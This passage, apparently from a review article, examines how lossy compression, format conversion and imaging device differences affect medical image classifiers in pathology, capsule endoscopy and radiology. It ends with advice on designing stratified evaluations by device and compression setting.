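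Small gains from such training are hard to verify because separately trained networks differ by chance. Jo and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet18, at each compression ratio and tested it at the same ratio. Its AUC varied between 0.80 and 0.84 from no compression to 5,000:1, with no clear trend, and was highest at 15:1. A developer who had compared only 15:1 with no compression might have concluded that light compression improves accuracy.

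Compressing training data can also save storage. *The Effect of Lossy Compression on 3D Medical Images Segmentation* (2024) reports that compressing training images up to 20-fold did not reduce the networks' segmentation quality on four medical datasets. This supports compressing a developer's copy of the data while the hospital keeps the originals.

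## Pathology slides that are compressed again

Jo and colleagues could test their mammogram classifier on uncompressed files, but pathologists seldom have any. A slide scanned at high magnification can measure 200,000 by 100,000 pixels, which takes about 60 gigabytes at three bytes per pixel, and one biopsy often produces several slides. JPEG shrinks such a file about tenfold with little visible damage, as Høibø, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning-based compression of giga-resolution whole slide images*. Scanners therefore usually compress the image as they save it, without keeping an uncompressed copy.

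In *Unlocking the Potential of Digital Pathology*, Fischer, Neher and colleagues (2024) point out that most compression studies start from slides that are already JPEG files. Two widely used public datasets, Camelyon16 (lymph nodes checked for breast cancer) and PanNuke (cell nuclei from 19 tissues), are saved at a JPEG quality of 80.

An experiment that starts from slides already compressed by the scanner measures only the additional damage from later compression. Suppose that each compression adds a mean squared error of 6.5, and that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. The recompressed image then has a PSNR of 40 decibels compared with the scanner's file, but only 37 compared with the image before any compression. The experiment also cannot show whether the first compression had already made the classifier less accurate.

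Fischer and colleagues used one large public collection of images from patients with rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, that had never undergone lossy compression. Even at quality 80, JPEG greatly reduced the measured quality of these images, and newer formats did better at the same file size. However, the team evaluated these images only by PSNR and similar scores, and used Camelyon16 and PanNuke for tasks with expert labels.

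### Copying compressed data or encoding it again

Most scanners save slides in the manufacturer's own format, so laboratories that want to share or archive them often convert them to DICOM. The simplest way is to copy the compressed data unchanged into a new file, which is what Imaging Data Commons, a public archive of cancer images, does. If the two formats organise the picture differently, the converter has to decode the pixels and encode them again. wsidicomizer, an open-source converter, converts Aperio SVS, Hamamatsu NDPI and Philips TIFF files without further loss, but loses some image data when it converts 3DHistech's MRXS and Leica's SCN files.

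Compressing an image a second time can add error even at a nominally better setting. In the earlier rounding example, a step of 10 changed a coefficient of 37 to 40. A second encoder with the same blocks and step leaves it at 40, but one with a finer step of 7 changes it to 42, which is further from the original 37.

Recompressing an image with the same step still causes new errors if the new 8 by 8 blocks start a few pixels to one side of the old ones. Each new block then contains parts of several old blocks, so its coefficients are generally no longer multiples of the step, and the encoder rounds them again. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) describes a way to test this misalignment separately, using JPEG at quality 100, which leaves the block grid in the image without visibly degrading the image.

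### Frankfurt slides converted by two tools

Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025), in *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, converted bladder, ovarian and prostate slides from a hospital in Frankfurt to DICOM. The originals were MRXS files with a JPEG quality of 80. SlideMaster, the manufacturer's converter, also uses quality 80, and its files were about 370 megabytes smaller than the originals on average. An open-source converter uses quality 90 by default, and its files were about 250 megabytes larger. The higher quality number is a little misleading, because the open-source converter keeps one pair of colour values for every four pixels, while SlideMaster keeps one for every two.

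A pathologist and several scientists compared matching tiles (small square crops) side by side on a monitor and saw no difference. The check was informal, and nobody made diagnoses from the two versions.

The team then trained networks to tell original tiles from converted ones, using ResNet18 and three foundation models (cTransPath, Virchow and Virchow2). For each tissue, at least one of the four could distinguish them. Tiles from the open-source converter were easier to recognise, with accuracy about 20% higher on average. At the lower of two resolutions, none of the networks could recognise SlideMaster's bladder tiles.

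The differences the networks detected were small. In cTransPath's features, the average distance between a converted tile and its original was between 0.10 and 0.42, while different tiles from one bladder slide were about 3.5 apart. Like the photoacoustic units, the conversion could become a shortcut if, for example, a hospital converted its old cancer slides for a research archive and took the healthy ones straight from the scanner.

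### Cancer detection before and after conversion

To test the effect on cancer detection, Mayer and colleagues trained networks on public slides to classify tiles as cancerous or healthy, then tested them on all three versions of the Frankfurt bladder and ovarian slides. Combining eight training sets, two resolutions and four networks gave 64 scenarios. In another 24 scenarios, they trained networks on one version of the Frankfurt slides and tested them on public slides. In both experiments, they compared the predictions with annotations of cancerous and healthy tissue, so the results measure accuracy rather than agreement between versions.

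| What changed | Scenarios | Significant changes | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 64 | 5 | Losses and gains; in the one scenario where both measures changed, accuracy fell by about 4% and AUC by 0.07 |
| Training images | 24 | 2 | Small gains in AUC, one of about 0.001; no significant change in accuracy |

The scenario with the loss of 0.07 used Virchow, a training set of 17 bladder slides, the lower resolution and the open-source converter. A loss of that size would matter in a clinic, but clinics should not use a classifier trained on only 17 slides. Some other scenarios improved significantly, including some with each converter.

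Conversion may still have had an effect in the 59 scenarios without a significant change. The team trained each network 50 times and compared the results using tests such as Mann–Whitney, which treat the scores on original and converted tiles as separate samples, even though the same networks classified both versions of each tile. As in the two-scanner example, ignoring the pairing makes a small, consistent difference harder to detect. The 50 repeats also used the same 17 bladder or 38 ovarian test slides, so they show how results vary between training runs but not between groups of patients. The paper does not report how many tiles were classified differently after conversion.

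The gain of 0.001 is statistically significant but too small to matter. In another training scenario, the AUC was 0.929 with the original tiles, 0.927 with SlideMaster's and 0.925 with the open-source converter's. That loss was larger than the gain but did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The results give little reason to avoid training on converted slides.

### Compression, stitching and resampling

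The two conversions changed more than the compression. An MRXS file stores overlapping tiles that software has to stitch together. The team read the originals with OpenSlide, an open-source library that leaves faint seams. The open-source converter uses the same library, so its files have the seams too. SlideMaster uses the manufacturer's own stitching, which leaves none. A difference between an "original" tile and a SlideMaster tile may therefore come from a seam in the original.

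Stitching cannot be the whole explanation, because networks most easily recognised the open-source converter's tiles, which have the same seams as the originals. Mayer and colleagues conclude that recompression is the main factor and stitching a minor one.

The paper gives less weight to resampling. A slide file holds the same picture at several resolutions, and software can produce the smaller versions in different ways. At 1 micrometre per pixel, the lower of the two resolutions, the open-source converter's average SSIM ranged from about 0.84 for one bladder patient to 0.92 for another, while SlideMaster's was nearly constant. Using SlideMaster's compression settings in the open-source converter did not remove this variation. The paper infers that the two tools generate the smaller versions differently. The loss of 0.07 in AUC occurred with the open-source converter at this resolution,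 so resampling may have contributed to it.

The study best isolates recompression by comparing the originals with the open-source converter's full-resolution tiles, which have the same seams. Networks could tell these apart too, which suggests that recompression alone leaves a detectable trace.

The team also suggests that re-encoding at the original quality is better than at a higher one, because the open-source converter at quality 90 caused more significant changes than SlideMaster at 80. This is plausible, as the rounding example shows, but the tools also differ in stitching, resampling and colour sampling. The team made a third set of files with the converter at quality 80 but did not use it in the cancer tests. Including it would have separated the effect of the quality setting from that of the tool.

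A laboratory can avoid the problem by running the classifier on the scanner's file before converting it, but it then has to keep that file to reproduce the result. It can also store the decoded pixels losslessly in DICOM. Mayer and colleagues estimate that this would make the DICOM files three to four times larger.

### Tumour outlines under JPEG 2000

Format conversion typically involves mild compression. Ji, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency*, tested much stronger compression on 86 lung cancer slides from a hospital in Seoul. Their networks segmented the images, marking the pixels that belong to a tumour, rather than classifying patients or slides. The team compared the results with pathologists' outlines.

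Three of the four networks were convolutional, which means that they build up their analysis from small neighbouring areas. They shared a design called U-Net but had different feature extractors. The fourth, SegFormer, is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. All four trained only on lossless copies. The table shows their Dice scores on test tiles:

| JPEG 2000 ratio | MobileNetV3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | SegFormer (transformer) |
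|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless copy | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.768 | 0.821 |
| 10:1 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| 20:1 | 0.790 | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| 40:1 | 0.770 | 0.650 | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| 80:1 | 0.749 | 0.591 | 0.546 | 0.546 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks withstand compression better than transformers, and suggest that this is because they concentrate on local texture. At 20:1, the transformer lost about twice as much as any of the three convolutional networks. But at 80:1, the transformer lost 0.28, ResNet-50 lost 0.22 and MobileNetV3 lost only 0.08. The convolutional networks differed more from one another than ResNet-50 did from the transformer, even though all three concentrate on local texture.

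One transformer is not enough to support a claim about transformers in general, because SegFormer's result could also depend on its size, its training or the way it turns features into an outline. A fairer test would compare several networks of each kind, of similar size and with similar accuracy on uncompressed images.

The paper recommends compression ratios of 5:1 to 10:1, at which the Dice score fell by no more than about 0.02. It also suggests that mild compression might help by removing noise. But at 5:1 the Dice score rose by 0.0001 for two networks and fell slightly for the other two, which offers no real support for this idea. The recommended range may not suit other tasks, since the paper cites earlier work in which detection of breast cancer in lymph nodes stayed stable up to 24:1.

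The Dice score does not measure how many diagnoses would change. A fall from 0.82 to 0.74 could mean that many borders moved slightly or that the network missed a few tumours entirely. The Dice score can also stay the same while the network becomes less certain, because a pixel counts as tumour whenever the network's confidence exceeds 0.5. In the paper's example, the transformer's confidence dropped from 0.95 on the lossless copy to 0.68 at 20:1 compression, which would leave the marked area unchanged.

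The baseline images had probably been compressed already, because Ji and colleagues made them from Hamamatsu scanner files, which normally contain JPEG data. They call these PNG copies an ideal reference with no information loss, but a PNG copy preserves any damage from the first compression. The team worked at half the scanner's full resolution, which probably averaged out some of that damage.

### Accuracy or agreement with an earlier answer

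Some older studies measured accuracy against experts' labels, while others measured how closely results on compressed images matched those on the originals. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* (Chen, Janowczyk and Madabhushi, 2020) did both. It compared results on three tasks with experts' annotations. When JPEG 2000 reduced the files to 3% of their uncompressed size, the F1 score for outlining cell nuclei fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. At 4%, the AUC for outlining cancer in lymph nodes fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

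Both networks analysed the slides at low magnification, which may have made them less dependent on fine detail. Their "uncompressed" images had also been compressed already. The nuclei images came from scanner files saved at a quality of 70, and the lymph node images came from Camelyon16.

To test agreement, Chen and colleagues took 77 measurements of the nuclei, such as their shape and spacing, and compared each with its value on the original image. Many changed substantially once the PSNR fell below 40 decibels, whereas the outlines became clearly worse only below 30. Between 30 and 40 decibels, the network still found the nuclei well, but a program that predicts a patient's outcome from such measurements might have produced a different result.

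The paper also reports that pathologists' compression limits were close to the networks'. For each task, one pathologist named the strongest compression at which they would feel comfortable doing the work, so the pathologists' limits reflect their confidence rather than their accuracy.

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, tested a prostate cancer classifier on tiles from several scanners. They kept only the tiles it had classified correctly at a JPEG quality of 80, so its F1 score started at 1.0. On these tiles, the expert's label and the classifier's earlier answer are the same, so the test measures agreement with that earlier answer.

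The F1 score began to fall at a quality of 75 but stayed above 0.95 down to 15. With 50,000 tumour tiles in each test set, and about as many false alarms as misses, a score of 0.95 would mean that the classifier missed about 2,500 tumour tiles it had previously detected.

Testing only the tiles that a classifier got right before compression distorts the result. Suppose that a classifier is right on 9,500 of 10,000 tiles, and that compression makes 300 correct answers wrong and 200 wrong answers correct. Its real accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. A test on the 9,500 tiles alone exaggerates the loss, showing a fall from 100% to 96.8%. It also misses the 200 answers that became correct. The excluded tiles may include many of the borderline cases, whose answers are the most likely to change.

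Newer work often measures agreement without using a diagnosis at all. Fischer and colleagues proposed comparing a foundation model's features for the original image, $x$, with those for the compressed image, $y$, using cosine similarity:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists of features point in the same direction. The team compared six compression methods at 0.5 bits per pixel, a compression ratio of 48:1. The method with the highest average similarity had also given the best results for outlining nuclei and in an earlier classification test. This suggests the measure can help choose between methods, but it does not show how far similarity can fall before accuracy suffers.

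*Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same kind of measure to judge networks that learn to compress images. One network preserved the features that three foundation models extract better than JPEG did, at half the file size. A hospital would still need to test diagnostic accuracy before using such a method, because similar features do not guarantee that a small sign of disease has survived.

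### Training and testing at different qualities

A classifier trained on slides that were compressed once may later have to classify slides that were compressed twice. In *Deep Learning on Lossily Compressed Pathology Images*, Fischer, Neher and colleagues (2022) used repeated JPEG compression to test classifiers on many combinations of training and test image quality. Some combinations reduced performance, so the quality of the test images alone is not enough to predict how well a classifier will work.

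The direction of the mismatch also matters. *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression* (2024), which is not specific to pathology, trained models at six compression levels and tested each at all six. Accuracy was usually highest when the levels matched. It fell most when models trained on lightly compressed images were tested on heavily compressed ones, and fell less when the training images were somewhat more compressed. The Korean mammogram networks behaved similarly.

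Adding compressed copies to the training set can reduce the mismatch, but the benefit depends on how strong the compression is. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it raised the F1 score by only about 0.01 on test images with a PSNR of 30 to 40 decibels, and by 0.05 to 0.09 on much more damaged images with a PSNR of 21 to 27 decibels.

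## Capsule endoscopy tested across manufacturers and under JPEG

Most of the studies described so far varied either the device or the compression. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification*. They tested classifiers for images from a swallowed camera on recordings from another country, and then under JPEG compression. But they ran the two tests separately, so the results cannot show whether compression harms one manufacturer's images more than another's.

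### A swallowed camera and a map of blood

The small bowel is three to four metres long and hard to reach with an ordinary endoscope. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a capsule that carries a wide-angle camera, lights and batteries and films the gut as it passes through. One examination can produce 50,000 frames, few of which show anything wrong, and a doctor may need hours to review them. The classifier sorts single frames into classes such as normal lining, fresh blood, ulcer and angiectasia (widened, fragile blood vessels).

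The training images came from a public Norwegian dataset of 47,238 labelled frames from 43 videos, which Smedsrud, Thambawita and colleagues (2021) describe in *Kvasir-Capsule, a video capsule endoscopy dataset*. Yang, Xing and colleagues trained on 30 videos (31,820 frames), used six to decide when to stop training, and tested on seven (6,423 frames). They report the macro-AUC, the average of the AUCs for telling each of 11 classes from all the others.

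Their modified classifier receives two inputs besides the usual red, green and blue values. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs green and blue light more than red, so the program first calculates the share of red in each pixel:

$$H=\frac{R}{R+G+B}$$

A grey pixel has an $H$ of 0.33, and a reddish one with values of 180, 90 and 60 has 0.55. The program then converts $H$ into a blood score between 0 and 1:

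$$P=\sigma\big(\alpha(H-0.5)\big)\times e^{-r/\lambda}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve, $\alpha$ sets its steepness, and $r$ is the distance from the centre of the frame. The last factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0.14 in the corners, which gives less weight to the edges, where the capsule's light is weaker. This factor is also the second added input. The network could get all the information in both added inputs from the original frame, but adding them can change what it learns.

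On the Norwegian test frames, the added inputs raised the macro-AUC of an EfficientNet-B0 network from 0.760 to 0.783, averaged over six training runs with different random seeds. Five of the six runs improved. The gain is fragile, since it averaged only 0.010 when the team ran the same trained networks on another computer system, and only three of the six runs improved there.

The paper's main single-class result is that the AUC for lymphangiectasia (widened lymph vessels) rose from 0.24 to 0.34 and improved in every run. Both values are worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and even the modified classifier ranks a frame with lymphangiectasia below a frame without it about two times in three.

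The number of frames also overstates the evidence, because frames from one video look alike. When Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, raised the maximum number of videos per class from four to eight but kept the training set at 2,010 frames, 17 of 19 classifiers improved. For the same reason, 6,423 test frames from seven videos provide much less evidence than 6,423 independent images.

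### Which manufacturer made the images

Smedsrud and colleagues, who collected the Norwegian images, report that they came from the Olympus Endocapsule 10, although Yang, Xing and colleagues describe them as coming from PillCam capsules. The JPEG test used the same images, so the compressed images were also from Olympus.

The mistake matters for the test across manufacturers, which used ten videos (15,298 frames) from the German dataset described in *Galar* (Le Floch, Wolf and colleagues, 2025). The full dataset has 58 PillCam videos and 22 from the same Olympus system as the Norwegian images, but the Olympus videos supply 78% of the dataset's frames. Yang, Xing and colleagues do not say how many of their ten videos came from each manufacturer, so much of the "cross-vendor" test may have used images from the manufacturer the networks were trained on.

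The table shows the macro-AUCs of three networks, with standard deviations over six training runs for the German data:

| Network | Norway, standard | Gain from added inputs | Germany, standard | Germany, with added inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.760 | +0.023 | 0.636 ± 0.028 | 0.638 ± 0.044 | +0.002 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.746 | +0.018 | 0.735 ± 0.044 | 0.745 ± 0.022 | +0.011 |
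| ResNet-18 | 0.746 | −0.017 | 0.657 ± 0.055 | 0.647 ± 0.026 | −0.010 |

The paper's abstract states correctly for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but not for the other networks, that about 60% of the gain carried over to the German data. For EfficientNet-B0, the paper's main network, the figure is 8%. ResNet-18 scores 59% on the same measure, but only because the added inputs made it worse on both datasets and dividing one decline by the other gives a positive number.

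For EfficientNet-B0, the gain on the German data ranged from −0.053 to +0.039 across the six runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.05. The interval reflects only differences between training runs. With ten videos, differences between patients add uncertainty that the paper does not estimate.

The standard EfficientNet-B0's score fell by 0.12 on the German data, far more than any gain from the added inputs, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's fell by only 0.01. The drop cannot be attributed to the manufacturer, because the hospital, patients and labelling changed along with the capsules, and the two averages probably cover different sets of classes.

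Other work on capsules has the same difficulty. The best of Regmi and Jha's classifiers reached a Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of 0.207 on images from an Indian hospital, whereas their own network had reached 0.442 on Norwegian images. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, Hanson and Jha (2026) ranked 11 networks on the Norwegian data. This ranking matched the one on the German data fairly well but the one on the Indian data poorly, perhaps partly because the Norwegian and German datasets both used Olympus capsules.

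*Deep Learning Multi-Domain Model Provides Accurate Detection and Grading of Mucosal Ulcers* (Kratter, Shapira and colleagues, 2022) came closer to isolating the device's effect by using two PillCam capsules, the SB3 and the Crohn, at one Israeli hospital. A network trained to find ulcers in SB3 images had an AUC of 0.92 on Crohn images, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 57%. Ulcers appear in 5,058 of the 8,897 Crohn images, also 57%, so a program that called every image ulcerated would have done as well. The scores had probably shifted so far that nearly every image exceeded the threshold. A network trained on Crohn images was 88% accurate on SB3 images. Training on images from both capsules raised accuracy to between 94% and 98%.

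### Eight changes to the images

For the second test, Yang, Xing and colleagues altered the Norwegian test frames in eight ways. They report nine, apparently counting the unaltered frames. They tested one trained copy each of the standard and modified EfficientNet-B0, both from the same run.

| Change to the image | Standard | With added inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751 | 0.797 | +0.046 |
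| JPEG quality 80 | 0.749 | 0.797 | +0.048 |
| JPEG quality 50 | 0.747 | 0.799 | +0.052 |
| JPEG quality 25 | 0.718 | 0.798 | +0.080 |
| 20% darker | 0.748 | 0.775 | +0.027 |
| 20% brighter | 0.755 | 0.782 | +0.027 |
| Noise, SD 0.02 | 0.744 | 0.728 | −0.016 |
| Noise, SD 0.05 | 0.738 | 0.674 | −0.064 |
| Noise, SD 0.10 | 0.593 | 0.492 | −0.101 |

JPEG compression made almost no difference to the modified classifier, while the standard one lost 0.033 at quality 25. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 5 grey levels out of 255, was enough to make the modified classifier perform worse than the standard one.

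This run was not typical, because the modified classifier started with an advantage of 0.046, twice the average over the six runs. Its AUC for angiectasia was 0.916, against 0.528 for the standard classifier. Averaged over the 11 classes, that difference accounts for 0.035 of the 0.046. Across all six runs, however, the added inputs made angiectasia slightly harder to detect on average. The apparent resistance to JPEG could therefore be specific to this pair of networks rather than a result of the method. The team had already trained the other five pairs, so repeating the test on them would have taken little extra work.

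The team attributes the noise result to noisy pixels spoiling the blood map, but another of their experiments makes this doubtful. When they replaced both added inputs with zeros at test time, the macro-AUC fell by only 0.002, so the trained networks hardly use the map. Training with the map may instead have made the networks more sensitive to noise in the ordinary colour values. Repeating the noise test with the added inputs set to zero would distinguish the two explanations.

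The JPEG results show the effect of further compression, because the Olympus system had already encoded the videos with H.264, a lossy video format. As in the scaphoid study, the team applied JPEG after resizing the images.

### The missing cell

An interaction between device and compression means that compression costs more accuracy on one device than on another. Suppose that a classifier has these accuracies:

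| | Original images | Compressed images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Device B | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| Average, 90% from A | 91.6% | 88.4% | 3.2 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two losses, which is 12 points. An evaluator who tests compression on the pooled images sees a loss of 3.2 points and may accept it. Among 1,000 patients, compression causes 32 more errors, 14 of them among the 100 patients imaged on device B.

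Testing devices and compression separately does not show how the classifier performs on compressed images from device B. On original images, it scores 92% for device A and 88% for device B, and compression lowers the device A score to 90%. The true score for compressed images from device B is 74%, not the 86% expected if compression lowered that score by the same 2 points. Neither test includes this combination, so their results are consistent with any score for it.

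The capsule study has the same gap. It reports macro-AUCs for the original and compressed Norwegian images and for the original German images, but not for compressed German images. Even if it did, the German data would still have to be split by manufacturer.

If a classifier is already close to guessing on a device's original images, compression can lower its accuracy only slightly, so a small loss on that device does not show that compression is safe there.

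### Why compression could harm one device more

Noise is one possible cause, because noisy images produce larger files at the same quality factor. If a hospital instead compresses every image to the same file size, the encoder rounds the noisier device's images more coarsely, and faint signs of disease disappear with the noise.

Devices differ in noise. In *Name that manufacturer* (2020), a small network easily told apart head CT scans from two manufacturers, which the study attributes to subtle differences in noise or patterns. Reducing image data may also affect images from different instruments unequally. *Quantifying the effect of image compression on supervised learning applications* (2020) reports that converting microscope images from 16 bits to 8 changed the results by 5% on one type of 3D microscope and 15% on another, probably because noise passed differently through the processing.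 That conversion removes shades of grey, whereas JPEG removes fine detail, so the finding only suggests that JPEG might also affect devices unequally.

Sharpening can determine whether a faint edge survives JPEG compression. Suppose the edge produces a coefficient of 15 on a device that sharpens images and 10 on one that doesn't. With a rounding step of 24, JPEG restores the first as 24 and the second as 0. With a step of 5, both are unchanged. The two devices would therefore give similar results at high JPEG quality and different results at low quality. Sharpening also amplifies noise, which can offset the benefit.

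A frame's native resolution affects how much compression damage remains after the frame is shrunk. Olympus frames in the German dataset measure 336 by 336 pixels and PillCam frames 512 by 512. When software shrinks both to 224 by 224, each new pixel averages about 2 original pixels from Olympus and 5 from PillCam, so more of the PillCam compression damage averages out. But at the same file size, a PillCam frame has less than half as much data per pixel as an Olympus frame.

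Any compression the device has already applied also affects the result. Many slide scanners save at a JPEG quality of about 80, as Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues note, but others may use different settings. If a device has already rounded with a step of 24, a second encoding with the same step and the same blocks changes almost nothing, as explained for recompressed pathology slides. Images that a device saved with a step of 5 lose much more in the same test. The first device then looks robust only because its images had already lost that detail.

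Because these effects can work against each other, the device's specifications are not enough to predict which one will suffer more.

### Studies that come close to a full grid

No clinical study appears to have published accuracy for each device at each level of compression. Compression studies often use images from one place. For example, Ji and colleagues compressed lung slides from a single hospital, and they call their work a pilot.

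Tang's test of two retinal cameras is the nearest equivalent, though it varied image resolution instead of compression. When gradient boosting graded diabetic retinopathy, the gap in kappa between the Canon and the Nikon was 0.06 at 224 pixels, 0.17 at 392, and 0.22 at both 672 and 952. An evaluator who tested only the smallest images would have missed most of the camera's effect. But with the support vector machine, kappa was higher on the Nikon at every size, so an interaction between camera and image size found with one classifier may not hold for another.

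The German capsule dataset could be used to test combinations of capsule system and compression setting with little extra work. Its metadata list the capsule system for every video, and one hospital, in Dresden, contributed 38 PillCam and 22 Olympus videos. Compressing both groups at several settings would show whether performance losses from compression differ between the two systems within the same hospital. The groups would still contain different patients, and estimates would be imprecise for findings that appear in very few videos.

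## How to design the analysis

Many of the gaps in the studies described so far arose before anyone ran a classifier. The Mount Sinai team never built a test set matched on the scanner alone, the capsule endoscopy team compressed only its Norwegian images, and the Swiss mammography team chose and tested its thresholds on the same women. An evaluator can avoid such gaps by working in this order, and by writing down the first five steps before seeing any results:

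1. List every device and every encoding that images will pass through in the intended use, including export tools, archives and planned purchases.
2. Choose the strata, and decide what to do with small ones and with images whose device is unknown.
3. Choose the metrics, and fix the threshold that the clinic will use. Other patients' images must supply the data for setting it.
4. Set the largest acceptable loss on any device or at any compression setting, and calculate how many cases it takes to rule out a larger one.
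5. Split the data by patient, and keep some devices out of training altogether.
6. Check the labels and the device records.
7. Run the classifier on every planned combination of device and encoding, and keep the score for each image.
8. Make the planned comparisons. Then explore the results freely, but treat anything new as a hypothesis to test on other images.

The acceptable loss of performance is a clinical judgement. In a programme that screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, losing 5 percentage points of sensitivity means missing five more patients. People who set the limit after seeing the results can easily persuade themselves that the loss is small. The choice of metrics also depends on the clinical problem, as an international group of experts argue in their recommendations, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). For a screening tool with a fixed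 threshold, the main metrics are sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, with AUC as a supplement.

### Choosing the strata

The type of scan partly determines how finely to divide the images. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) divided seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained classifiers on images from one manufacturer or group of manufacturers, then tested them on other patients' images from both that group and the other. They repeated each experiment ten times.

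| Type of scan | Datasets | Comparisons | Average change in AUC on the other group | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 2 | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 to +0.005 |
| X-ray | 1 | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 to −0.018 |
| CT | 4 | 7 | −0.022 | −0.056 to +0.013 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that CT does best because its settings are more standardised. In MRI, staff can change several timing and angle settings, and each one alters the contrast between tissues. An MRI analysis may therefore need to stratify by scanning protocol as well as by scanner.

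The evidence for the ranking is weak because the X-ray figure comes from a single dataset and the MRI figure depends heavily on prostate scans. On the breast MRI dataset alone, the average drop was 0.034, not much more than for CT.

The largest drop also overstates the effect of the scanner. A prostate classifier trained on Siemens images had an AUC of 0.79 on Siemens images and 0.51 on images from other makes. But a classifier trained on images from those other makes reached only 0.69 on the same non-Siemens images. Roughly 0.10 of the drop may therefore reflect harder images or patients, or a smaller training set, and the rest the mismatch between scanners. An evaluator with enough data can make the same check by training a second classifier on images from the new device.

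Grouping images by manufacturer alone can be too coarse in brain MRI, as it was in mammography. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) found smaller scanner effects on second-generation Siemens models than on first-generation ones, but no significant difference between generations for GE or Philips. A reasonable default is to stratify mainly by device model and to record the software version and individual unit for follow-up. If some device models have too few images, analysts can specify in advance which ones to merge.

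Testing a classifier at a new hospital does not necessarily test it on a new device. In *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, Rahman and Bagci (2026) trained networks to classify radiographs of single teeth as healthy, decayed, crowned or root-filled, using images from one clinic in Dhaka and one in Cumilla, Bangladesh. Their best network had a macro-F1 (the average of the four classes' F1 scores) of 0.979 in cross-validation. When they trained it at one clinic and tested it at the other, its macro-F1 fell by only 0.008 on average.

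Both clinics used the same X-ray unit and sensor, so this result is not evidence that the network can cope with new equipment. Rahman and Bagci state that their test measures a change of population, not of device. The network may also have a problem with tooth decay that the average doesn't show. It detected 94% of decayed teeth in cross-validation, but 88% after training in Cumilla and testing in Dhaka. With only three training runs, the interval around the 88% extends about 15 points either way, so the drop could be due to chance.

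### Splitting by patient and holding out devices

The dental images also show why the data must be split by patient. The 5,300 images came from 3,243 people, 1,293 of whom had teeth in more than one class. Splitting the images at random would put teeth from the same mouth in both the training and test sets, and the network could score well partly by recognising the mouth. Rahman and Bagci cite experiments on retinal OCT scans in which improper splitting raised the Matthews correlation by up to 0.43.

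A split by patient is enough for devices that the classifier trained on. To support a claim about other devices, the evaluator needs devices that played no part in training, in choosing the model or in setting the threshold. The number of such devices then matters as well as the number of patients. Suppose that a classifier works on all $k$ held-out devices, and that these are a random sample of the devices on the market. The 95% upper limit for the share of devices on which it fails is

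$$f=1-0.05^{1/k}$$

If a classifier passes on every device in a random held-out sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of all devices where it would fail is 63% with three devices and 26% with ten. Few teams can hold out ten devices at once. The others can train the classifier several times, leaving out a different device each time, although this tests the training method rather than the final classifier.

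### Missing and incorrect device records

Device names in DICOM headers need cleaning before results can be grouped by device. One manufacturer may appear under several spellings or company names, so *Shape Over Intensity* (2026), a study of brain aneurysms, merged the entries into standard groups such as "Toshiba/Canon". *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends using software to find missing fields and out-of-range values, and checking headers against the hospital's orders and reports.

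These checks can miss an entry that is plausible but wrong. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) describes a network that measures how well an MRI scan matches its header. In a test with deliberately altered headers, the network detected large errors almost perfectly but subtle ones less reliably.

Images without a device record should form their own stratum. An export tool that strips the header may also have compressed the image, so dropping these images could remove the cases on which the classifier does worst.

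A header error can also create an apparent difference between devices. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested networks on chest radiographs from the Mayo Clinic and found that performance was 6% lower on images from Fujifilm machines than on those from Carestream machines. Fujifilm supplied 38% of the images, more than any other manufacturer, so a lack of training data is an unlikely cause.

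Ilse and colleagues suspect that the way their program selected images affected their comparison. For each visit, it chose images marked "original" in their headers over those marked "derived", meaning processed from another image. Some original Fujifilm images were apparently marked incorrectly, so the program may have chosen worse ones. The team reports no test of this explanation, but one would be to repeat the comparison on visits with only one image, where the program had no choice to make.

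### Searching for unrecorded groups

When the records are inadequate, software can search for groups in the images themselves. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart on chest radiographs. They clustered 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using the classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image network. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded information such as age, race and X-ray view.

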